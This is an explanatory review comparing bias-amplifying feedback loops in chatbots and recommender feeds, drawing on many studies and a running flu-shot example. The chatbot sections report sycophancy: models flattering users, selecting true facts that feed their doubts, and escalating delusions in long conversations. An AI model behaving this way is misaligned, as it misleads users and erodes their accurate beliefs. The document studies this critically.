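# Feedback loops between users and chatbots, and how they compare with amplification by recommender systems

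## How a feed and a chatbot each form a feedback loop with their users

Recommender systems produce the feeds of YouTube, TikTok and Facebook. They choose and order existing items, such as posts or videos, for each user by predicting how that user will respond. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude writes new text in reply to what its user types. Either one can form a feedback loop with its user, in which the output changes the user and the user's changed behaviour becomes the next input.

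Such a loop can be harmless, as when a music app learns a listener's taste. The concern is bias, a systematic tilt in a judgement, a belief or a selection of information away from what the full evidence would give. A loop amplifies bias if the tilt grows as it passes between user and system. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed in experiments with 1,401 participants that interactions between people and AI systems can amplify bias, and that the effect was larger than in interactions between people. Their tasks tested perception, emotion and social judgement, so it is unclear how far the result applies to someone asking a chatbot about politics or medicine.

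Take a woman, Ruth, who has a mild suspicion that the flu shot is more dangerous than her doctor admits.

### On a video platform

Ruth comes across a video of a nurse describing a severe reaction to the shot and watches it to the end. YouTube says on its help pages that the video now playing is the main signal for the next suggestion, while the homepage relies mostly on watch history. So a single viewing can affect what she sees within seconds and again the next day.

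The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes the ranking method, which is much the same on all the big platforms. Software first cuts the available items down to a few hundred candidates. It then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each one and lists them roughly in order of that estimate. Engagement means measured use, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Companies have longer-term goals as well, but they can measure engagement immediately for every item in the feed. YouTube predicts watch time. X predicts fifteen actions for each post, including blocks and reports as well as replies and reposts, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

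The estimate is based mostly on past behaviour. The software finds users whose records resemble Ruth's and checks how they responded to items like the candidate. If many people who finished the nurse's video also finished one about vaccine injuries that officials supposedly hide, that second video moves up her list. The software can do this without representing vaccines or doubt. When Ruth watches the video, her record changes, and the software uses the updated record for the next ranking.

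Platforms do try to limit the loop. They spread a feed across topics and posters, and they show people unfamiliar material to find out whether they like it. YouTube says it surveys viewers about their satisfaction, considers a channel's reputation and uses outside evaluators, though these are the company's descriptions of its own intentions. A firmer limit is that people are hard to predict. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Ruth passes over nearly everything the feed offers her, so the loop depends a good deal on her own choices.

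### With a chatbot

Now suppose that Ruth opens a chatbot instead and types that she is having doubts about the flu shot. The chatbot uses a language model, which engineers have trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model writes its reply a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text before it: the developer's standing instructions, Ruth's message and the reply so far. Before release, developers also use preference training to adjust the model towards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly.

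Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It arises partly because people often rate agreeable answers highly. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) summarises a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than human judges did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone.

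Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, but a chatbot can be sycophantic without stating anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) has an example that fits Ruth's case. Suppose the day's news has two items: a study that finds no link between vaccines and autism, and a report of a child's severe allergic reaction after a flu shot. A reply that mentions only the allergic reaction is true, and it supports her doubt. If Ruth takes it for a fair sample of the news, her doubt grows, and she may next ask how often doctors fail to report such reactions. That question shows more suspicion than her first message, and the chatbot bases its next reply on it. The direction of the loop depends on where she began. If she had written that her parents distrust vaccines but she isn't so sure, the same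 habit of agreement would have strengthened her trust in the shot.

The feed had to infer Ruth's interest from what she watched, whereas the chatbot has her opinion in her own words. The feed could also show her only videos that already existed. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, regard this as a difference in kind, because search engines and social media filter existing information while language models generate content on demand. A chatbot's reply can therefore go further than the user's question did. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) documents chatbots rephrasing what a user had said, extending it, and adding that it had grand implications. In those logs, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user. The logs come from extreme cases, so the figure doesn't show how often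 this happens in an ordinary conversation about flu shots.

*When the Loop Closes* (2026) makes a stronger claim about the underlying mechanism, that a model given a user's picture of the world will produce text consistent with it, because models by default optimise for coherence with the preceding text. This is probably too strong, since chatbots do sometimes correct users. Models also have factual knowledge and training that can pull against the user's view.

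### Where the chatbot loop can run

Ruth's exchange so far is a loop within one conversation. The model produces each reply from the conversation so far, including its own messages, so a belief strengthened in one reply helps to shape the next. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) reports 300 simulations of this kind, in which the simulated user and the chatbot increased each other's paranoia. Evidence from real people is more limited but also suggests a loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed over 390,000 messages from 19 people's delusional conversations and found that the person had the stronger immediate effect, while the chatbot acted as a "flywheel" that kept the delusion going over time.

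If the chatbot keeps nothing, this loop stops when Ruth closes the window. Memory, the information about a user that a chatbot keeps and uses in later conversations, lets the loop continue. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. From April 2024, ChatGPT could save notes, mostly when a user gave a strong cue such as asking it to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without being asked, and in June 2026 it began to roll out a more capable version. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (Grush, 2026) describes memory as a feature of all three products.

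Dobson (2026) explains in *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* that a chatbot remembers earlier exchanges when the application places selected summaries of them beside the new prompt. The language model itself does not change. If Ruth asks about the flu shot in October and her son's measles vaccination in March, the March answer could start from a note that she distrusts vaccines, even though she may never have said so. Gaertner (2026) argues in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that these records contain the system's interpretation of what a user meant more than what the user said. He also describes a tool Google launched in March 2026 that moves memories from other companies' assistants into Gemini, so the record can persist when a user switches chatbots. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how users can inspect, correct or switch off what ChatGPT remembers,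 but warns that the summary they see may be incomplete.

A much slower loop could run through all users at once. According to the same help page, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns that setting off. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how models could learn people's beliefs, repeat them to people, and then learn them again from the people they have influenced. The error is double counting. Ruth treats the chatbot's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains the views of users like her, and the developer treats her views as independent of the chatbot.

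Qiu and colleagues model this loop with one chatbot and N − 1 users who do not talk to one another. In the model, λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. The group converges on the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1. Above 1 it does not, and in their simulations it settled confidently on a false value. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1. The model leaves out fact-checking and any knowledge the chatbot gets from sources other than people, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge can counteract the loop. They also found that, in real conversations with GPT models, the diversity of concepts in users' messages fell after the release of some new versions and stayed lower. In some cases diversity rose over time. A new release also changes who uses a chatbot and what for, so the falls are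 consistent with the loop but do not establish it.

A feed also pools everyone's behaviour, but uses it to predict what Ruth in particular will watch. Preference training mostly fits a chatbot to its users collectively, so the slow loop, if it is real, would make people more alike. Memory gives each person a separate loop, which makes the chatbot's design more like a feed's.

### Hardening, escalation and narrowing

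Amplification can take several forms, and arguments about feeds and chatbots often slide from one to another.

Hardening is growing confidence in a view the person already holds. Ruth suspected that the flu shot was dangerous, and now she is sure of it. Batista and Griffiths produced something like this in an experiment in which 557 people talked to a chatbot to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was only that all three numbers had to be even. People who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 grew more confident in their guesses, but only 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of people whose chatbot showed them random sequences that fitted it.

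Escalation is a shift over time to more extreme content or a more extreme position. Ruth's feed escalates if it goes from the nurse's story to videos about deliberate poisoning, and Ruth escalates if she goes from doubting one vaccine to rejecting all of them. The feed can escalate even if Ruth's views don't, because people watch plenty of things they don't believe.

Narrowing, a shrinking of the range of views and facts a person comes across, can happen even when no opinions are involved. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search* (2026) compared ways to search for live events on a platform that kept no user profiles. People who used a chat interface searched an average of 1.10 event categories, compared with 1.87 for people who used ordinary filters.

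The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* uses "echo chamber" to mean an enclosed media space that can magnify messages and shield them from rebuttal, whatever its cause. People may well have chosen to be there. A filter bubble is an echo chamber that ranking algorithms have produced without any active choice by the user. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "echo chamber" for both, and cites a common definition that includes the reinforcement of opinion. Under that definition, readers can easily mistake a study that finds like-minded networks for one that finds hardened beliefs.

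In practice, a narrow range of sources and hardened attitudes can occur separately. The Reuters Institute's review notes that people who rely on a single news source mostly use large broadcasters with politically mixed audiences, which does not obviously push them towards an extreme. It also reports that in the United States, exposure to the other side's content can strengthen partisans' existing attitudes.

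Separating the outcomes also resolves some apparent contradictions between studies. Steve Rathje and colleagues, whose work Iyer summarises, measured extremity and certainty separately after people had discussed political issues with GPT-4o. A version prompted to be sycophantic raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The version without that prompt did not significantly raise extremity. This is compatible with the number-guessing experiment, in which an ordinary chatbot inflated confidence, because a person can become surer of a view without moving to a more extreme one. The two experiments also used different models and very different tasks.

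### The positions in dispute

Many people expect chatbots to affect users as feeds did, or to do worse. Chandra and colleagues cite nearly 300 cases, collected by the Human Line Project, in which long chatbot conversations left people highly confident in outlandish beliefs. They also quote Senator Amy Klobuchar, who told a congressional hearing in October 2025 that chatbots could start users "going down a rabbit hole", a phrase familiar from arguments about YouTube. The argument that chatbots will do worse rests largely on their ability to write whatever fits the user's view.

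Others expect chatbots to moderate opinion. A model trained on a broad body of text and tuned to users in general might well give Ruth something close to mainstream medical advice. In Rathje's experiments, a chatbot prompted to disagree with people lowered their extremity by 2.28 points. This is evidence that a chatbot can moderate opinion when set up to do so, but it doesn't show that ordinary chatbots do.

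Other researchers doubt that feeds put many people in echo chambers. A 2022 Reuters Institute review cited estimates that 6 to 8% of the British public live in partisan online news echo chambers, and found that selection by search engines and social media generally leads to slightly more diverse news use. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 129 studies, attribute much of the disagreement to method. Studies of ties between like-minded users often support the echo chamber hypothesis, while surveys and other work on people's wider media use tend to challenge it. If the sceptics are right, feeds did little harm, and chatbots that had the same effect would also do little. The case against chatbots would then have to rest on evidence about chatbots.

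## The case that recommender systems escalate what people see

The main argument that recommender systems escalate what people see is that small differences in what people click on add up. A platform can cause this just by continuing to show people more of whatever they responded to last time, even if it doesn't favour extreme material.

### How small differences compound

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) expresses the argument mathematically. The model assigns each user a level of interest, μ, in each item, which can be a single video or a whole category such as vaccine injuries. At every step, the system shows a few items, the user clicks on some of them, and the system updates its estimate of the user's interests. The user's interests also change. In the simplest case, μ rises a little for an item the user clicks on and falls a little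 for one they pass over.

Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it drifts arbitrarily far from where it started, and they prove that this happens under weak conditions. Suppose there is some level of interest above which a further rise is always possible, and below which a further fall is always possible. Then interest in an item that the system keeps showing will eventually pass any limit, in one direction or the other. If there is also a steady average push outwards at the extremes, interest never returns. For example, if each step multiplies interest by 1.05, interest doubles about every 14 steps.

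In this model, the user drives the change. Her interests would degenerate even if the system picked items at random, though slowly. The recommender affects the speed, and under some further assumptions, interests degenerate fastest when it predicts them perfectly and always shows her favourites. In simulations with five items on screen at a time, every system except the random one soon settled on the five items that reinforced themselves most. Showing people unfamiliar material can even make things worse, because it helps the system find those items sooner. As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items and limiting how often the system shows each one.

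"Extreme" here describes the strength of a user's interest, which the model predicts will grow even if the the subject is as harmless as sourdough. The model predicts escalation toward more extreme content only if the items that reinforce themselves most are also the most extreme, and nothing in the mathematics implies that they are. The model also covers a single user and treats items as unconnected. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) argues that this is inconsistent with how many recommenders work, since they rely on the connections between users and items.

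A later model does use such connections. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) studied matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each user and item by a short list of numbers and predicts a match from the two lists. Facebook (2021) cautiously summarised the result as showing that the recommender can amplify people's preferences for certain kinds of user behaviour. In the same work, a test on a real video recommender increased engagement by up to 2% by showing people less content that might be objectionable. So letting the feedback loop continue does not always benefit a platform that wants engagement.

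A feed can escalate even if the user's taste never changes. Suppose that 10% of the videos in Ruth's feed are extreme, and that she clicks on an extreme video 1.2 times as often as on any other. Suppose also that the mix of videos in each round matches the mix of her clicks in the last one. Of 1,000 videos, 100 are extreme and 900 are not. If she clicks on 12% of the extreme ones and 10% of the rest, she makes 12 clicks on extreme videos and 90 on others, so extreme videos make up 11.8% of the next round. The odds have gone from 1 to 9 to 1.2 to 9, and every further round multiplies them by 1.2 again:

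odds of an extreme video after n rounds = 1.2ⁿ ÷ 9

After twelve rounds, 1.2ⁿ is about 8.9, so the odds are almost even and extreme videos fill nearly half the feed. Ruth still clicks on 12% of them and 10% of everything else. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the size of that difference.

| Clicks on extreme videos, relative to others | Extreme share after 6 rounds | After 12 rounds | After 24 rounds |
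|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as often | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| 1.05 times as often | 13% | 17% | 26% |
| 0.9 times as often | 6% | 3% | 1% |

If people click on extreme videos slightly less than on others, the same loop removes those videos from the feed. The example also assumes that clicks determine everything Ruth sees. If half of the videos in each round came from a fixed mix that was always 10% extreme, such as subscriptions and general news, the extreme share would level off at about 12%. If only a tenth came from that mix, it would level off at about 50%.

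Whether real feeds escalate therefore depends on how much more people engage with extreme material and on how closely their feeds follow their engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which sensational, moralising and toxic posts, and posts hostile to the other political side, attracted more engagement. The evidence on toxic posts includes a field experiment.

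### What automated accounts found

To see how closely a feed follows behaviour, researchers have mostly used automated test accounts that watch chosen videos and record what the platform shows next. Since the researchers control everything the account does, any change in the recommendations must come from the platform.

The largest of these audits is now dated. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) ran 100,000 accounts on YouTube as it was in the early 2020s. Each account watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds each, from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded each account's homepage and followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 videos. They placed each video on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right) based on who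 had tweeted it and which well-known partisans those people followed.

The homepages closely matched the training. The first video was very left for 58% of the very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. This is personalisation, which could narrow what someone sees, but it isn't escalation. To test for escalation, Haroon and colleagues looked at the trail of suggestions. Over 20 videos, the average slant of what accounts watched moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very-right ones. But the very-right accounts got 37% more very-right suggestions by the end of the trail, with no comparable growth for the very-left accounts.

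More worryingly, the share of suggestions from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first video to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the accounts came across at least one of these channels. The odds grew by about 9% with each video, less than half the rate in the flu-shot example. The share fell after the tenth video, and Haroon and colleagues suspect this was because the channels further down the trail were missing from the lists.

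People can cite this audit for two different conclusions because its wording changed between versions. An earlier version, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), reported that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". The published version says that the increases in extremity were too small to be meaningful, which fits the numbers better.

These audits are also limited because their automated accounts took every suggestion, whereas real people ignore nearly everything a feed offers. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, point out that such audits find a path to extreme content, but records of real users mostly don't show them taking it. Automated accounts have no opinions, so an audit can measure escalation in a feed but not in a person's views. The audits' findings about feeds also conflict.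 Haroon and colleagues found signs of a tilt to the right, but Dolan (2023), in *YouTube’s recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests*, reports on another audit in which YouTube mostly steered accounts towards the centre, and did so faster from the far right than from the far left.

Newer audits of TikTok suggest that whether its recommender escalates what people see depends on the topic. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026, using a language model to decide which videos each account would watch in full, like and bookmark. Some accounts started with an interest in one contested topic and then also watched any cooking videos that came up. When the topic was American politics, political videos soon made up 60 to 80% of the feed and stayed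 at that level. When it was climate change or vaccines, the topic almost disappeared and cooking videos replaced it. TikTok showed the accounts that had started on anti-vaccine videos an average of two videos about vaccines in 15 days. If Ruth had opened TikTok with her doubts about the flu shot and also liked recipes, it might well have shown her mostly cooking videos.

Accounts that backed one political side did not drift further towards it either. They got a steady supply of videos from that side and an occasional one from the other. Four accounts that watched both sides equally did drift slightly towards videos critical of the American right, which Pecher and colleagues think may reflect the news at the time. They also warn that TikTok may treat new accounts differently from established ones.

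Skipping videos doesn't entirely undo the effect of an earlier search. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), automated accounts searched TikTok for mental-health content and then behaved differently from one another. On the first day, sensitive videos made up 31 to 36% of each account's feed. The feeds then diverged according to what the accounts did, which is direct evidence of a loop. But sensitive videos still appeared for accounts that avoided them, and at least 98.5% of sessions included a potentially harmful video among the first 40.

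### What engagement ranking selects

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm picked for 806 real users in February 2023 with the tweets those users would have seen without it. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the algorithmic feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then mixed the two sets together and asked the user about each tweet.

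The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets normally vary. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 each. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading the algorithm's tweets, people felt somewhat worse about their political opponents (0.17) and very slightly better about their own side (0.08).

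People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, but they rated its political tweets lower. This weakens the defense that the algorithm only gives people what they ask for. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what people said they wanted, hostility fell, but almost entirely because tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side dropped out. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore make a feed less hostile but also show people fewer opposing views.

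The comparison covers one moment, so it shows what the ranking selects but not whether the selection grows more extreme over months. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, propose a way this could happen. They asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as tradition or concern for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts available to each user. People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts the algorithm moved up tended to express values opposed to the user's own, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study Republicans showed a slight match.

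The proposed explanation is that people argue with posts they dislike. X's ranking code, published in 2023, could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who replies angrily to posts she dislikes raises her predicted engagement with similar posts, sees more of them, and replies again. Epstein and colleagues call this a flywheel and say that nobody has yet tested it causally. Their own data on personal engagement are limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If they are right, a feed can escalate even for someone who disagrees with everything in it, which would be nearly the opposite of an echo chamber.

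### Switching X's algorithm on and off

None of this shows that a feed changes what people think. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, an experiment run in the summer of 2023. At the time, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, which reorders posts and adds some from accounts they don't follow, and a chronological feed of the accounts they do follow. The researchers recruited active American users, 76% of whom said they normally used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and surveyed them again. The final sample was 4,965 people.

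Because people started from different feeds, this was in effect two experiments. One measured the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who hadn't been using it, and the other measured the effect of switching it off for people who had. The table gives the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their usual feed.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
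|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, while switching it off had no significant effects. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. Engagement rose by 0.14. The rise in engagement may not hold at all times. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a simulation from October, switching to the chronological feed increased engagement in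 about a third of the months.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lopsided result to the accounts people follow while using the algorithm, which keep appearing in their feeds after it is switched off. They recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see under each setting. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones than the chronological feed. It also had 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, and by the end their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who had used the algorithm for years would already follow such accounts, so switching it off would change less.

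This could also explain why experiments on Facebook and Instagram that replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed found no political effects. But the people Gauthier and colleagues studied had chosen their original feeds, and those on the chronological one were older, more educated and more interested in hard news. The lopsided result remained after adjustment for such differences, though Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that it could still come from traits they did not measure, such as a desire for control.

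The experiment found a shift to the right and no detectable change in party loyalty or in hostility between parties. Democrats' views barely moved, whereas they should have moved left if feeds mainly amplified each person's existing leaning. Conservative posts also made up a larger share of the political posts in Democrats' algorithmic feeds (9.3%) than in their chronological ones (5.4%). The algorithm did favour activists from the user's own side, which fits amplification better. Overall, the result looks more like a shift in one direction than a move towards both extremes.

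The figures also give some reason to doubt that the effect keeps growing. After seven weeks, 25.2% of people new to the algorithm called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 23.4% of long-standing users. For Zelensky, the figures were 40.9% and 41.0%. If the effect kept compounding, the long-standing users should have shifted further than the new ones. The shift seems to level off, although this comparison is not randomised and the groups differ in other ways.

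### Making a feed more or less hostile

X's algorithm did not affect hostility between parties in that experiment, but the content of a feed can. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model identified political posts with at least four of eight warning signs, such as support for undemocratic practices or opposition to working with the other party. Before the experiment, these posts made up 10.6% of what people saw. For a week, the extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'.

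Afterwards, people rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. Both estimates are imprecise, ranging from nearly zero to more than four degrees, but chance is a less likely explanation because feelings moved in both directions.

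So hostile posts can make people more hostile. The loop also requires people's engagement to bring them more hostile posts, but the experiment provides less support for this step. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. In the worked example, the factor of 1.2 would then apply to politics in general, and the feed would become more political without becoming more hostile. This is hard to reconcile with what Milli and colleagues found on the same platform a year earlier. One possible explanation is that X's ranking depends heavily on replies, which hostile posts may attract even when they get no more likes.

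In a longer experiment, Stray and colleagues gave 9,386 people a browser extension that could alter their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants got either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. Taken together, the alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, while time on X rose by about a third of a minute.

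The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw their usual feeds on their phones, and Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform made the same changes for everyone. Even so, months of altered feeds changed people's feelings no more than a single week did in Piccardi's experiment. The comparison is loose because the two studies changed different things and measured feelings slightly differently. But if ordinary feeds had been making the control group steadily more hostile, the difference between the groups should have had months to widen.

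## The case that viewers' own choices matter more than the algorithm

Changing people's feeds for months has altered their opinions only a little, possibly because people mostly arrive with their opinions already formed. Several groups of researchers argue that most of the extreme content people watch comes from demand, meaning that users want it and would look for it anyway through searches, subscriptions and links from other sites. The algorithm's effect is the difference between what people watch with its recommendations and what they would have watched without them. Counting extreme videos can't separate this effect from demand, because someone who subscribes to an extremist channel and someone who keeps accepting YouTube's suggestions may watch the same videos.

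These researchers are mostly responding to a claim about YouTube. In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". The next year, YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and it later said watch time from such recommendations had halved. Almost all the evidence for the demand view dates from after that change.

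### Who watches extremist channels

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) tracked what 1,181 American adults watched on YouTube between July and December 2020. Participants installed a browser extension that logged the pages they visited and saved the recommendations YouTube showed them. The study compared this viewing with expert lists of 290 extremist channels, such as David Duke's, and 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The alternative list is broad and includes Joe Rogan's channel, which accounted for more than a fifth of the time participants spent on alternative channels.

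Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 15% watched one from an alternative channel. Of those who watched an extremist channel, 52% watched at least one that they already subscribed to. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of all views of extremist channels. Just 0.6% of participants, the equivalent of about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on these channels.

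Many of these viewers had held hostile views for some time. For 851 participants, Chen and colleagues had answers to a 2018 survey that measured hostile sexism with questions such as whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain of discrimination. Their model predicts that someone with the lowest score would spend 0.08 minutes a week on extremist channels, and someone with the highest score 51 minutes. About half the views of alternative and extremist channels came directly from outside YouTube, only somewhat more than the 41% for ordinary channels.

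Chen and colleagues also counted "rabbit holes", adding four conditions one at a time.

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to the channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
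| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1.0% of participants met all four conditions and ended up on an extremist channel. Longer YouTube sessions did not lead to more extreme viewing either.

The strict definition favours the demand view because it excludes everyone who already subscribed, and some of them may have subscribed after an earlier recommendation. Subscribing also leads YouTube to recommend more from the same channel, so it can be part of the loop. When people watched an extremist channel, 41.1% of the recommendations they saw led to another extremist video. People who subscribed to no extremist channel accounted for 51% of the times someone followed a recommendation to one. They were a far larger group, so this was rare for any one of them, but YouTube was probably introducing some of them to the material. Chen and colleagues describe their count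 of rabbit holes as a lower bound.

### Comparing real viewers with bots

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) devised a way to estimate what people would have watched if they had left the choice to YouTube, which viewing records can't show. From a panel of 87,988 American desktop users, they took histories of 120 consecutive YouTube videos, each history from one person. They chose 125 of these histories, including 93 from people whose news viewing was mostly far-right. Such histories made up about 1% of the total, so a random sample would have contained hardly any.

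For each history, the experiment went as follows:

1. Four automated accounts, or bots, watch the person's first 60 videos in order. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
2. One bot, the control, goes on to watch the next 60 videos that the person really watched.
3. The other three stop copying the person and follow recommendations for 60 videos. One always takes the top suggestion in the sidebar next to the video, one picks at random from the sidebar, and one picks at random from the homepage.
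4. The researchers score each video by the political slant of its channel, and subtract the score of each recommendation-following bot from that of the control.

Suppose a man's own viewing averages 0.20 to the right of centre, while the bot that takes the top suggestion averages 0.08. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the 0.12 gap to his preferences. If the bot had ended up further right than he did, the gap would be negative, and the algorithm would be pushing further right than he chose to go.

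The average gap was positive for all three ways of following recommendations. It was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Each far-right video among a person's first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, on a scale where the standard deviation is 0.08, so 20 more would widen it by at least half a standard deviation. The bots' viewing did not become steadily more or less partisan over the 60 videos. Results were much the same for far-left viewers, and for bots that subscribed to the person's three most-watched channels.

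The gap was wider after someone had watched several far-right videos in a row. Earlier research had found that people go on to watch more after such a burst, which could mean that YouTube's recommendations shift too much in response to a brief interest. But the wider gap means that viewers were moving toward far-right videos ahead of the recommendations.

In another experiment, bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 videos and then switched to a centrist's viewing. After about 30 more videos, their sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. This took no longer for bots that had watched 120 far-right videos. The homepage also became moderate on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed an occasional far-right video after 90, and it changed more slowly for bots with the longer history. If vaccine videos work the same way and Ruth loses interest in the flu shot,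 videos about it could soon disappear from her sidebar but might still appear on her homepage for some time.

However, the gap is a flawed measure of preference, because the control bot copies what a person watched while YouTube was recommending videos to them. If that person always clicked on the most partisan of 20 suggestions, the method counts those clicks as their preference, even though they might never have found the videos without YouTube. A bot that takes the top suggestion, or a random one, doesn't click selectively in this way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that YouTube didn't push passive viewers towards extremes, but weaker evidence that it didn't help active viewers get there.

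### What the algorithm adds

In *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022) studied YouTube's recommendations without letting real users choose among them. Participants logged into their own accounts, opened a starting video, and then clicked more than 20 times on the recommendation in whichever position the researchers had assigned. The recommendations shown to liberals and conservatives diverged as they went on, but were only slightly different by the end. The researchers found little evidence that many people reached extreme videos.

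These findings fit the demand view, but YouTube also moved everyone, including liberals, towards moderately conservative videos and an increasingly narrow range of them. There was little sign of escalation towards more extreme videos. Demand would not move people who want different things in the same direction, so the algorithm must have contributed to the shift.

Yu, Haroon and colleagues found a clearer effect of the algorithm on what people watch in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (2024). They ran a month-long experiment with frequent YouTube users and analysed the results for 1,188 of them. For two weeks, a browser extension played videos from reliable news channels in the background every ten minutes for some participants, so that YouTube would treat news as one of their interests. Other participants saw a banner about the benefits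 of following the news.

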